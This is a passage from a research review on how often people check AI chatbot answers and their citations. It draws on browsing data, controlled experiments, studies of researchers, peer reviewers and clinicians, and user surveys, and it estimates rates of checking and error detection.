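The second bracket removes changes that affect every edition, such as a seasonal dip. The method works only if the English edition would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others. The study covers 52,262 English articles and their counterparts, and visits to the English articles are estimated to have fallen by about 15%. The fall was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for science and technology, perhaps because a short answer is enough for more of the questions that lead people to culture articles.

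The 15% depends heavily on comparing numbers of views rather than percentages. English articles went from an average of 1,458 daily views to 1,216, a loss of 242. The other editions, pooled, went from about 153 to 133, a loss of about 21. The difference is 221 views, or 15% of the English starting level. In percentage terms, the English articles lost 17% and the others 14%, so English traffic fell only about 4% further than theirs. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan chose absolute numbers partly because a publisher's income depends on total views. But that comparison assumes that English articles, with almost ten times the traffic, would have lost the same 21 views a day without overviews.

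Even a 4% fall in Wikipedia's traffic is compatible with the 40% fall in the experiment, because the 40% applies only to searches with an overview. Wikipedia's traffic also includes visits from searches without one and from readers in countries that did not have the feature yet. If one in ten visits would normally have come from a search that now showed an overview, and overviews cut those visits by 40%, total traffic would have fallen by 4%.

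Other sites may gain from Google's AI overviews. Zhang (2026) studied the discussion site Reddit, where overviews can cite ordinary communities but not those marked as unsuitable for work. After overviews arrived, engagement in the ordinary communities rose relative to the excluded ones. People may go to Reddit to join a conversation, which is harder for a summary to replace than an encyclopedia article.

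### Satisfied readers or missed checks

One explanation for the lost clicks is that people got what they needed. Agarwal and Sen write in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary for the Indian School of Business, that "users were content with the answers on Google's own page". That is probably true for many questions, and a visit to the source would have added nothing.

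The survey at the end of the experiment gives this explanation only limited support. The groups with and without overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with no measurable difference between them. Agarwal told Seufert that participants might have forgotten small conveniences by the end of two weeks, though the survey did detect the AI Mode group's dissatisfaction. More importantly, the ratings don't measure whether people got correct answers, because someone who believes a false answer can still be satisfied with it.

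The other explanation is that people who would have opened a source read a summary of it instead, and so lost a chance to notice errors. A result in the April draft fits either explanation. When overviews were visible, people who were comfortable with AI tools made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than other participants, but when the extension hid the overviews, the two groups clicked about equally often. The people comfortable with AI tools may get more out of a summary, or they may question it less.

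AI overviews more often displaced reading a single source than comparing several websites. With overviews hidden, people made 0.62 clicks per search and clicked at least once in 46% of searches. Every search with two or more clicks adds at least one click beyond the first, so at most 0.62 − 0.46 = 16% of searches can have had more than one. With overviews visible, 27% of searches had an outbound click, and in those searches people could at least have compared the summary with a page.

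That could leave people with more false beliefs, depending on whether the overview is wrong more often than the page they would have opened and whether they would have noticed the errors. Agarwal and Sen did not grade the overviews for accuracy, check whether participants noticed errors, or test what they had learned.

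## Controlled experiments on how citations affect trust and checking

Controlled experiments let researchers decide who sees citations, plant false answers or bad links, and ask people what they think. Browsing records show which links people open but not what they believe, and researchers who use them seldom know which AI answers were wrong. In experiments, unopened citations make an answer seem slightly more trustworthy, even when some of the links are bad. Opening a source helps people reject false answers, though many still accept them.

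### Trust as the absence of monitoring

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which suggests that trusting someone means not monitoring what they do. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to watch the repair. If this is right, researchers can measure people's trust in a chatbot by how little they check its citations.

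From this idea, Ding and colleagues predict that people who doubt an answer will check its citations more often. They also predict that an answer with citations will earn more trust than one without, even from people who never check, because being able to check is reassuring in itself. If both predictions hold, the citations that make checking possible also make people less inclined to do it.

But people also skip checks for reasons other than trust. They may not care whether the answer is right, or they may find checking too much work. A low check rate therefore doesn't prove that readers believe what they read, so researchers also have to ask about trust directly.

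In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific. Each participant asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, chosen at random. Some participants got citations to relevant pages, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got citations to random pages taken from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared only as small numerals, and participants had to hover over one to see its web address.

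| Citations per answer | Average trust | Participants who checked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 (58%) |

The difference in trust between one citation and five is small enough to be due to chance. Participants were right not to place more trust in extra links, since the number of citations does not predict accuracy.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Their regression, which adjusts for traits such as age and education, gives only weak evidence that random citations raised trust. Trust ratings were 0.394 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.268 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so random citations added about 0.13 points compared with none. The paper does not test this difference.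 Its standard error would be about 0.1 if all the ratings were independent, but each person gave ten, so it is probably larger.

The gap in trust between relevant and random citations is hard to explain, because the numerals looked the same and people could tell which kind they had only by pointing at one, which they did for about a tenth of the answers. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, roughly 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. A drop of that size in a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by less than 0.1, so most of the gap may come from chance differences between the 87 people with random citations and the 110 with relevant ones. If so, the plain averages are the better guide, and a numeral adds about 0.4 points of trust whether or not it leads to a relevant page.

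Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%), and 42.1% of the people with citations checked at least once. A "check" here means only that someone hovered over a citation number and saw the web address. That is enough to notice that an answer about astronomy cites a recipe site, but not to find out whether the page supports the answer. Some checks may have been accidental. If each citation number had an independent 25% chance of being hovered over during the session, five of them would produce at least one "check" for 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of people, more than the 58% who checked.

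People gave lower trust ratings when they checked more, as expected if trust means not monitoring. This is only a correlation, since doubt may have led people to check, or the address they saw when checking may have lowered the rating they gave afterwards. Random citations did not seem to make people more wary, however. People who checked one trusted the next few answers as much as before, and people given random citations checked less often than people given relevant ones.

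### What unopened citations do to belief

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how bad links affect trust in a much larger sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers copied from Google's AI summaries to nine set questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Of these participants, 785 saw the answers with clickable references and 814 saw the same text without them. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into one trust score.

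References raised the trust score by 0.091 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. With a sample this large, the effect on trust is unlikely to be chance, but it is small: 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4.5% in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

Li and Aral then replaced one link with an invalid one in three answers per person, chosen at random from seven. Trust fell by 0.021 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.048 to a rise of 0.006, so an invalid link removed at most about half of the trust that references had added. This supports Li and Aral's conclusion that references increase trust even when some are invalid.

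For five of the seven questions, the replacement was a broken link, and for the other two it was a working link to an irrelevant page. The result for irrelevant pages is much less precise (anywhere from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.12), so the experiment can't rule out that readers noticed them. It also didn't include an answer whose links were all bad.

Li and Aral left two of the nine questions out of this comparison because Google's own answers were already faulty. The answer about how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation and cited an article on fighting deflation. The answer about vaccines recommended a booster for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. Readers could have caught either error by reading the cited page.

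The experiment did not measure how often people checked sources. Li and Aral counted all clicks on a page, including those on the rating buttons, and people with references made 0.33 more clicks per question than people without. We can't assume the extra clicks opened sources, because the count also differed by about 0.4 between groups whose answers had no links. Time spent is slightly better evidence of checking. People with references spent about six seconds longer per question, with most of the extra time going to the first three questions. Li and Aral looked for signs that participants noticed a bad link in the first answer, when participants were paying the most attention, and found none. They did not measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

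In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) tested whether showing sources more prominently makes readers more critical, as some designers hope. The 394 participants, all Americans, used a chatbot to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no sources or sources in one of four layouts: a list they had to expand, cards that appeared when they pointed at a citation, a list below the answer, or a sidebar with each source beside the matching text.

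The layouts had little effect on how credible or useful people found the answers. However, people who had the sidebar moved further toward agreeing with the position they were researching, and He and Liu suggest that constantly visible sources may make an answer more persuasive.

That result is weaker than it looks because the estimated effect, 1.89 on a log-odds scale, applies to a conversation with zero citations, where the sidebar would have been empty. The model lowers the effect by 0.06 for each citation. At 26 citations, about the number people saw in a later experiment by the same researchers, it is 1.89 − 0.06 × 26 = 0.33. The sidebar and the list below the answer were also found to reduce how much people felt they had learned, but by the same calculation both effects are close to zero at 26 citations.

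### How often participants open sources

Ouyang and Narechania asked twelve undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, a task that should have encouraged checking. The researchers did not mention the references, so any checking was the students' own idea. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they pointed at them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The researchers do not report how often the students judged accuracy correctly.

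Twelve students are far too few to measure a click rate or rank nine chatbots. The 12% average could come from one student who clicked every time and eleven who clicked 4% of the time. The sample is still evidence that fewer than half of such students click most of the time. An average of 12% means that at most two of the twelve clicked more than half of the time. If half of all such students clicked that often, a random sample of twelve would include two or fewer of them less than 2% of the time. These twelve volunteered after an email at one university, so the calculation applies at best to similar students.

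Layout changes how often people look at sources more than how often they open them. In He and Liu's experiment, each participant pointed at source cards about 25 times when the cards were always visible and about 4 or 5 times when they were not. Clicks were rare in every layout, ranging from 0.32 per person with pop-up cards to 0.85 with the expandable list, over conversations of at least four answers. The cards displayed a title, a site name and a short extract, so participants may have felt less need to open the page.

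In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) repeated the essay task with 372 people and did more to direct them to the sources. Participants had to watch a video on how to access and verify sources, and could not submit an essay until it cited at least four sources. The chatbot gave each participant about 26 citations.

| Layout | Times a participant opened a source to read | Total reading time | Citations in the essay |
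|---|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Pop-up cards | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| List below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

The median session lasted almost 23 minutes, so reading sources took up between 2% and 5% of a typical session. People with pop-up cards cited at least four different sources but opened a source only 1.2 times on average. As a group, they must have left more than two thirds of the sources they cited unopened and relied on the chatbot's account or the extract on the card. If the chatbot misread a source, they could then repeat the error in their essay and cite the source for it.

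The layouts produced no clear differences in trust. When there were many citations, an automated grader scored the sidebar group's essays higher for critical thinking, but it assessed how people argued, not whether their facts were right. Neither of He and Liu's experiments measured accuracy.

### What opened sources do to accuracy

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot group, fewer than half knew the answer to any given question. Each question came with a response from a supposed AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time, though participants did not know this.

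The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it linked to three real web pages, most of them accurate and relevant. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere. The table gives the share of participants who answered correctly.

| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
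| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources improved participants' accuracy by about 8 percentage points when Theta was wrong and 4 points when it was right, averaged over responses with and without an explanation. The experiment assigned sources at random, so the gain can't be explained by more careful people seeing them more often. Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Real chatbots usually explain their answers, and when Theta gave a false answer with both an explanation and sources, 77% of participants accepted it.

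Participants opened at least one source for 25.8% of the responses that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. Those 45 accounted for 180 of the 318 responses where participants opened a source.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. Opening the source may not have caused this difference, because people who click may already be more careful. The random assignment of sources allows a second estimate. If sources helped only the people who opened them, the quarter who clicked accounted for the whole 8-point gain, an average of about 32 points each. The margin of error for that estimate is wide and extends down to about 13 points, roughly the difference between those who clicked and those who did not. Opening a source probably helps,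 but it is uncertain how much.

People opened a source for about 25% of the false answers (the check rate c) and then rejected 37% of those answers (the detection rate d), so they checked and rejected 0.25 × 0.37 ≈ 9% of all false answers. The 37% may overstate the effect of checking, since some of those people would have rejected the answer anyway. Even so, it is low given that the sources were mostly accurate, possibly because the researchers collected the links by asking the AI search engine Perplexity to justify each answer, including the false ones. The pages may therefore not have stated the decisive fact plainly.

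People who opened nothing rejected another 18% of the false answers. Some must have guessed, since rejecting one of two options is enough to pick the other. Others probably noticed that a response contradicted itself. For example, Theta's false answer claimed that Brazil has two thirds of the continent's population, but gave populations of 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve false explanations contradicted themselves in this way, and participants rejected them 30% of the time, compared with 17% for consistent ones.

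The experiment also found some evidence that sources reassure readers, as critics of citations expect. When a false answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%, so sources may have discouraged another way of checking. Some of the extra confidence came from people who had read a source and rightly rejected the answer. More importantly, the experiment found no sign that unopened sources led people to accept more false answers. When Theta was wrong, people who left the sources unopened were correct 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people who had no sources to open. However, people chose whether to click, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

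Opening an unrelated source can also make people reject correct answers. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study with six people. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct, and some linked to an unrelated page. After opening an unrelated source, participants accepted only 16% of the answers, so they probably rejected many correct ones. They opened sources for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and for 30% of the others.

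These figures can only illustrate the idea. The totals imply that when participants did not check the source, they accepted every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching source. The two kinds of answer should have looked the same to anyone who had not opened the source, so much of the difference must be due to chance.

Checking may work better when the evidence is short and close to the claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyzes records of website visits. When users point at a figure, such as the share of shoppers who abandon their carts, they see a citation showing the steps of the calculation behind it. In one experiment with 90 people, where every claim was correct, participants with these citations rated the claims as more accurate than participants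 with no explanation did. In another experiment with 90 people, where some claims contained errors, participants with citations rated the false claims as less accurate than participants who saw computer code or no explanation did.

Good evidence should change beliefs in this way, raising belief in true claims and lowering it in false ones. The result may not apply to ordinary citations, because a web page is much longer than a list of calculation steps.

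### Whether paid participants check less or more than other people

Participants in these experiments checked more often than people do in everyday browsing, but the measures differ.

| Experiment | People | Task | Check rate | Effect of sources on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 303 | Rate answers to their own questions | Pointed at a citation for 9.8% of cited answers | Not measured |
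| Li and Aral | 4,927 | Rate answers to nine set questions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | Answer eight factual questions | Opened a source for 25.8% of answers with sources | 8 points higher when the AI was wrong, 4 when it was right |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 | Judge the accuracy of answers | Clicked about 12% of the time at most | Not reported |
| He and Liu (2025) | 394 | Write a short essay | 0.3 to 0.9 clicks per person | Not measured |
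| He and Liu (2026) | 372 | Write a short essay with four citations | Opened a source 1.2 to 4.5 times per person | Not measured |

By comparison, Pew's panel clicked a citation on about 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview, and participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment did so in at most 2.6% of searches. Those rates include people who never read the summary, whereas participants asked to rate or use an answer have to read it.

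People may also check more than usual when they know researchers are watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues held video calls with 16 people who thought aloud while working through similar questions with ChatGPT. These participants clicked sources 63.8% of the time, more than twice the rate of the 308 who worked alone online. In the second half of each call, the researchers also suggested asking ChatGPT for sources, which may explain some of the difference.

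Instructions can have a similar effect. A video about verifying sources, or a reminder that links are clickable, draws attention to sources that people at home may overlook. Kim and colleagues also asked participants not to search elsewhere, which left the links as the only outside evidence.

Other features of these experiments discourage checking. Participants usually get a fixed fee whether their answers are right or wrong, and being wrong about Brazil's population has no consequences for them. Kim and colleagues paid $3.75 for a session with a median length of about 15 minutes. People spent roughly a minute longer on a question when they opened a source, so doing this for all four responses with sources would have added about four minutes and cut their hourly rate from $14.70 to less than $12. Someone making a real medical or financial decision has a reason to take that extra time.

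It is also unclear whether the extra attention lasts. In Li and Aral's experiment, references led participants to spend extra time mainly on the first three questions, so a short experiment may overstate how much people check once they are used to a product. But in Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked about as often at the end of their ten questions as at the beginning.

None of these researchers varied the consequences of a wrong answer for participants, so we can't tell from the experiments how much more people check when a decision matters. Agarwal and Sen's participants provide a partial comparison, since they were also paid volunteers who knew that software recorded their clicks, but they were searching for things they wanted to know. They still opened very few citations, so having a question of one's own is not enough to make checking common, though most everyday searches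 carry little risk if the answer is wrong.

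## Studies that watch researchers and other professionals verify AI output

Studies of professionals who use AI in their own work suggest that they check only some of its claims, mostly those that look odd or matter to them. These professionals usually have more reason to care about accuracy than people paid to take part in an experiment, since a researcher may put a claim in a paper and a doctor may base a patient's treatment on one.

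### What made academic researchers check

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers use AI tools on tasks they had already planned. The participants were eleven doctoral students and five postdocs in fields from law to data science, and most used ChatGPT. Each hour-long Zoom session included 30 minutes of work, during which participants thought aloud, and a 15-minute interview. To avoid influencing participants, Visani Scozzi and colleagues told them the study was about information seeking and mentioned verification only at the end.

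How much people checked depended on the task. Those looking for literature followed links and looked papers up in search engines. Of the three who wanted ideas for a research proposal, two did not check the sources, and one explained, "It's the idea that counts". People who asked for a summary of a paper they knew checked parts of the summary, but they often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. Summaries of unfamiliar papers need more checking, because someone who has never read the paper depends most on the summary.

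Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or similar work. Waiting saves effort, because much of what a researcher reads never gets used. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that researchers may never get around to checking, and a false claim can shape their thinking in the meantime.

All 16 participants compared answers with what they already knew, and they often went to the source when the two conflicted. Odd wording also led them to check. One participant felt that a summary "doesn't use the language the authors used", and another noticed that the AI had merged two items in a list. Two became suspicious because a long answer cited no more than five references in the text but listed many more, 33 in one case.

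Other features discouraged checking. A neatly formatted reference list reassured one participant, and some accepted answers that mentioned authors or concepts they recognized. Another participant looked up one of four quotations, found it in the source, and accepted the other three. One correct quotation is weak evidence about the rest. If each of the other three independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, there would be about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one was wrong.

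Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model and decided that it "kind of doesn't matter". That was reasonable for someone reading for a different purpose, but the error stayed in the summary. The model of surviving errors assumed that readers remove every fault they recognize. If they remove only a share a, the number that survive is

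E × (1 − c × d × a).

A reader who examines three of ten faulty claims, recognizes 80% of those as faulty and corrects half of the ones they recognize will remove 1.2 faulty claims on average, compared with 2.4 if they corrected every one they recognized.

These sessions show how people check but not how common each habit is. Even if the 16 were a random sample of researchers, a count of six would be compatible with a true share of about 15% to 65%. Thinking aloud also misses many of the times people don't check, because they seldom mention a quick decision to read on.

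### Which checks worked

Visani Scozzi and colleagues give examples of successful and failed checks but do not report a success rate. They count a check as failed when the participant could not confirm the claim, even in a case where the participant caught a fabricated citation. That participant searched for the reference in Google Scholar and on the linked page and found it in neither, because the AI had made it up.

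Participants commonly checked claims by opening the source and searching for the relevant words. This method depends on the AI keeping the source's wording. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and got no results, then dropped the word "theory" and found the passage. Others gave up on searching because they could not remember the AI's exact phrase or the AI had reworded the idea. A reader who stops after one failed search may wrongly conclude that the source doesn't support the claim.

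Asking the chatbot for better sources was less dependable. One participant working in a new research area asked three times and received fabricated references in academic format, along with the same two links each time. A narrow question could work, as when a participant asked whether a particular paper mentioned a certain impairment.

Some participants compared answers from different chatbots. Agreement between chatbots is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, but two that draw on the same web page can repeat the same error. One participant, who did not trust ChatGPT's worked example of a formula, checked it more independently by recalculating the values in a programming tool.

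Checking also led one participant to reject a useful paper. Consensus, a search tool for research papers, had wrongly labeled it a systematic review (a survey of existing studies). The participant opened the link in Consensus, believed the label, and discarded the paper because they weren't interested in reviews.

### How often experts opened citations

*Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports click counts, which Visani Scozzi and colleagues did not collect. In 90-minute video sessions, 21 people with technical expertise, many of them doctoral students, each used one of three AI search tools, and also Google for comparison. They asked questions about their own specialties and then about public controversies such as whether zoos should exist. The researchers encouraged them to click on links. The table gives averages per question.

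| Tool | Sources displayed | Sources pointed at | Sources clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.00 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Bing Copilot | 4.46 | 2.10 | 0.76 |
| YouChat | 3.57 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Google | – | 11.81 | 3.80 |

Participants opened about 26% of the sources that Perplexity displayed, 17% of Copilot's and 30% of YouChat's, assuming every click opened a different source. They probably open a smaller share in everyday use, because they were encouraged to click during the study.

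On Google, participants had to open pages to get a full answer, so many of their clicks were ordinary reading. The gap between the AI tools and Google therefore does not mean that people check Google's results more carefully. Once participants had pointed at a source, they were at least as likely to open it in an AI tool (36% to 61%) as in Google (32%). But they consulted fewer sources with the AI tools, which gave them fewer chances to notice when sources disagreed.

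Participants checked sources much more often when they disagreed with the premise of the question. Venkit and colleagues first asked for their opinions, then gave them questions worded for or against those opinions. Someone in favor of zoos might have to ask why zoos should exist, or why they should not. Participants clicked an average of 0.48 sources when the question matched their view and 1.72 when it did not. The difference is large, but the statistical test seems to overstate its certainty by treating questions answered by the same person as independent.

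This habit leaves one-sided answers unexamined if people tend to ask questions that assume what they already believe. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports an automated test in which between 50% and 80% of the three tools' answers to controversial questions gave only one side, usually the one implied by the question.

The experts could recognize bad citations when they looked. All 21 described sources that the tool had misread or that did not support the statements citing them. One had found a statement that was true but absent from the cited page. But Venkit and colleagues did not count how many such errors participants missed, and some participants admitted they would not normally check. "I'll just see that there is a source", one said. "That's it. I don't verify it." Another found an answer so confidently worded that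 it was convincing "without even looking at the source", then opened the source and thought it was bad.

### Peer reviewers

Even trained peer reviewers, whose job is to scrutinize research, leave most citations unchecked. Some of the reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed chose which citations to check by importance or curiosity, and also felt that checking was someone else's job. One called checking the literature "primarily the author's responsibility", and another estimated that only three to five of a hundred citations in a paper might be truly important.

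Fang and colleagues then surveyed 203 reviewers who had published at a 2026 conference on artificial intelligence or human-computer interaction. The most common obstacles were:

| Obstacle to checking citations | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Trouble finding the exact statement in the source | 63.1% |
| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 43.3% |
| No access to the cited paper | 40.4% |

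Few reviewers reported checking almost all the citations to work they did not know. They reported checking citations for a paper's methods more thoroughly than background citations. The odds of reporting a higher level of checking were about 3.6 times as high for methods citations (regression coefficient 1.27, e^1.27 ≈ 3.6), after adjusting for differences such as research field and experience.

Reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy also reported checking a larger share of them. If trust meant not monitoring, as Ding and colleagues proposed for chatbot users, we would expect these reviewers to check a smaller share. Perhaps reviewers who check many citations find most of them sound and come to trust them, or perhaps reviewers who take citations seriously give higher ratings on both questions.

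These are reviewers' own accounts, and under 5% of the people invited completed the survey. If people interested in citations were more likely to respond, the results overstate how much reviewers check them. Fang and colleagues examined the guidelines of six conferences and found that only one told reviewers to look up related work and citations.

Reviewers also check selectively when they read papers by human authors, so the habit extends beyond lay readers and predates AI text. It is easier to defend with a human author, who can be expected to have read the cited work and has a reputation to lose. Even that expectation is shaky, since Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which 80% of authors had not read the full text of papers they cited. A reviewer who trusts an AI report in the same way may be assuming that someone has checked the sources when nobody has.

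### Clinicians and linked patient notes

Hospitals now use AI to summarize patients' records, and some tools link each statement to the note it came from. Checking a statement this way is quicker than checking a web citation, because the software can take the reader straight to the relevant passage.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested an AI summarization tool with 46 medical students and doctors, using invented patient records. Clicking a sentence in the summary opened the original note and highlighted the text that best matched it. Participants liked being able to check medically important or unexpected statements without losing their place. The researchers did not report how many sentences participants clicked or how many errors they caught, and at least one of the researchers is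 affiliated with a company that sells such software.

A highlighted match is not proof of support. The tool turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared a summary sentence s with a note sentence t by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (s · t) / (|s| × |t|).

The tool highlighted the sentence with the highest score and classed a score of 0.70 or more as "verified". But sentences about the same drug can be very similar even if one gives a dose of 5 mg and the other 50 mg. The tool also highlighted only one sentence when the summary combined several. Clinicians therefore still had to compare the texts themselves.

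*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment with published figures, at Duke University's health system. Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave the system, Scout, 80,465 tasks. Every claim in its answers has a citation that opens a card with the original note or data. The main analysis covers who used Scout and what it cost, but not how often users opened the cards. That rate matters because Duke relies partly on users to catch errors. Users had saved 752 instructions for reuse, but only two had completed approval for use across the health system. The rules require clinicians to check the output every time they run an instruction they saved for personal use.

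Some clinicians check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. They changed only about 8% of the content but saved no time, because they still had to verify all of it. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox". In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who often relied on linked summaries worked more efficiently and no less accurately. Their accuracy may have come from good summaries rather than from catching errors.

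Professionals also miss errors when they check everything. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI summaries alongside the original text, marked important sentences that the summaries had left out, and corrected the summaries. Without help, they marked 50.4% of the true omissions. When software flagged possible omissions, they marked 60.3%, but the improvement could be due to chance. Their marks and the software's flags together covered 79%. Even with the software, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the sentences that the AI had made up.

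The three clinicians were co-authors, so they knew the purpose of the exercise and had good reason to read closely. Their check rate, c, was presumably near 100%, so the errors they missed were mostly due to a limited detection rate, d. With only three readers, the exact percentages may not apply to other clinicians. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a missing statement has no citation to click.

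### Readers of deep-research reports

A literature search found no study that measures how many errors people catch in a full deep-research report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes benchmarks that automatically grade the citations in such reports, but these benchmarks do not test readers. For *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), researchers assessed a few reports that Google's and OpenAI's agents wrote on the academic literature about language technology. They did not find a high rate of false information, though missing and incorrect sources made errors harder to identify and verify. Assessors cannot tell from such an exercise how many errors they overlooked.

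To measure that, researchers would need a report whose errors they had already identified, and readers who used it for a real purpose without knowing where the errors were. The researchers could then record which faulty claims the readers examined and which they recognized as faulty, and so estimate c and d separately. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI tools that write up medical consultations, proposes a similar study of which errors doctors catch before signing a note when they work at a realistic speed.

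*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) studies scientists who map where molecules and cells lie in tissue. It records how often participants inspected the AI's work but cautions that these counts do not measure how successfully they found errors. Some attempts to inspect the work failed, for instance because a file would not display or the AI never produced the plot a participant had asked for.

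### Cues that prompt a check and errors that give none

In all these settings, people decide what to check partly by how a claim looks. The table pairs the main cues with errors that would not trigger them.

| Cue | Example of what prompts a check | Error that gives no such cue |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A claim credited to the wrong author | A wrong figure on an unfamiliar topic |
| Disagreement | An answer that opposes the reader's opinion | A false statement that the reader already believes |
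| Odd or vague wording | A wordy passage with no clear meaning | A wrong number in a clear sentence |
| Doubtful source | A blog or an unknown journal | A claim that a respected journal never made |
| High stakes | A claim that will go into the reader's own paper | A false detail in the background section |

Some errors trigger nearly none of these cues. Suppose a report cites a real article in a leading medical journal for a 30% fall in deaths, but the article reported 13%. The sentence is clear, the source is respected, and a reader new to the subject has no reason to find 30% surprising. The journal's name may even make the reader less likely to check. Of the five cues, only high stakes would still prompt a check, because a reader can judge how much a claim matters without noticing anything wrong with it.

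In April 2026, clinicians at Duke found an error of this kind during a formal evaluation of Scout on hospital discharge summaries. Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of medication doses and added them up incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues report that the results looked plausible and that only reviewers who knew how clinicians document doses could spot the mistake. The clinicians caught it before any affected summary had entered a patient's record. Duke then had Scout copy medication information word for word and never calculate doses, instead of relying on users to notice errors.

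When a reader uses cues to decide which claims to check, the errors that remain are also harder for the next reader to catch. Suppose a report has ten faulty claims, four conspicuous and six inconspicuous. A reader checks 60% of the conspicuous ones and 5% of the others, and recognizes the fault in 80% of those checked. The reader catches 4 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 2.2 errors, and about 73% of those left are inconspicuous. A second reader with the same cues and rates would catch only about 1.2 more.

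## What people say about checking in surveys and interviews

Most people who use AI chatbots say they check the answers at least some of the time. Surveys and interviews can pick up checks that browsing logs don't record, such as asking a colleague. But the results depend on people's memory and honesty, and on what they mean by words such as "often".

### How chatbot users say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. The polling company YouGov drew the sample from its volunteer panel to match US adults in age, gender, race and education. 947 people said they verified answers some but not all of the time, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did.

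Respondents could easily count as people who verify answers. The questionnaire did not ask how often they verified answers in general. It listed seven methods, from searching online to talking to a friend, and asked how often people used each one. Warren and colleagues do not explain how they combined the replies. If "never" means never using any of the seven, someone who only discusses answers with a relative, and does so rarely, still counts as verifying some of the time. Hardly anyone could count as "always" verifying if that means always using all seven.

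The most common ways of checking were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what other internet users had written. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was were the least common.

Respondents could choose several reasons for checking. Most (58.5%) wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, and 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing the information with others. To test the AI's accuracy was a reason for 39.8%, and 38.9% checked because the subject was important.

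People disagreed about whether checking is worth the trouble. The table gives their average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| I often double-check AI answers | 3.41 |
| I check only if something seems obviously false | 3.12 |
| I assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise | 3.10 |
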